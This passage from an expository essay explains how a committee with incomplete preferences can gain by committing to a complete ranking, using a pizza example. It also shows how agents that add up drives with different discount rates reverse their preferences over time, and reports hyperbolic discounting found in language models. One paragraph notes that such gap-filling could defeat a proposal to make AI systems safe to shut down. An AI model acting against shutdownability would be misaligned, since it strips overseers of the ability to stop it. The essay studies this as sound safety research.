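Wentworth later decided that committees like this tend not to last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, two people, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value the toppings like this:

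| Person | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose they are equally likely to face either swap. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto, David gains 2 points from the first swap and loses 1 from the second, while John loses 1 from the first and gains 2 from the second. Each is better off by half a point on average. They now have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If one swap is more likely than the other, they can give up their vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they have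 pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both like.

*Why Not Subagents?* sketches an argument that, in general, a committee with gaps like these can gain by committing itself to a complete ranking, and so has a reason to become an agent with a utility function. The paper lists several limits. The members need to expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the probabilities. They may have to revise the contract as they learn more. In the simplest version, they also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

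The argument matters in practice because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to help make AI systems safe to shut down. If such systems tend to fill the gaps in their preferences, his approach needs a way to prevent this. But even if the argument is right, it doesn't reduce the number of drives. After signing, John and David still have different tastes, although they choose as one agent would.

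### Drives with different patience

An agent that adds up its drives can sometimes reveal that it has more than one by changing its mind over time. Suppose one drive multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, and another multiplies it by 0.5. The agent weights the two drives equally and chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 12.5 that arrives one step later.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Total for 10 | Total for 12.5 | Preferred |
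|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10.60 | 10.68 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 14.00 | 13.25 | 10 |
| 0 | 20.00 | 17.50 | 10 |

From a distance the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but one step before the smaller one arrives, it switches to the smaller one. Neither drive would switch alone, because the patient drive always favors waiting and the impatient one always favors the smaller reward. But ten steps away, the impatient drive has discounted both rewards to about a thousandth of their value, so it barely affects the total.

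At any one moment, each reward has a single total, so the agent's preferences are transitive. A test for cycles would find none unless it mixed choices made at different times. An experimenter has to offer the same two rewards at two different distances to see the reversal.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general version of this result for groups of people. If the members discount at different rates, any efficient way of combining their utilities will be inconsistent over time, unless it follows just one member. The agent could stick to its plan by multiplying the patient drive's weight by 0.9 and the impatient drive's by 0.5 at each step. But then it would have to remember when it made the plan, and two agents in the same situation could choose differently because they started at different times. Silviu Pitis similarly showed in 2023 that an artificial agent's rewards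 can't be combined consistently without some record of the past if they have different discount rates.

A reversal still doesn't prove that there are two drives, because one drive can produce it by discounting in the same way. Suppose a single drive divides a reward's value by 1 + 0.5t, where t is the delay in steps. Then a reward of 10 now is worth 10, and a reward of 12.5 one step later is worth 8.3. If both are delayed by ten more steps, the first is worth 1.67 and the second 1.92, so the preference reverses. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and people's choices often show it.

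Mazeika and colleagues found hyperbolic discounting in language models too. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for more capable models. One of the two options was always immediate, so the experiment didn't test for preference reversals directly.

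These curves could come from one hyperbolic drive or from many drives that each discount at a constant rate. If each drive multiplies a reward's value by e^(−ρt), and the rates ρ follow an exponential distribution with mean r, then the average discount factor is exactly 1/(1 + rt), which a single hyperbolic drive could also produce.
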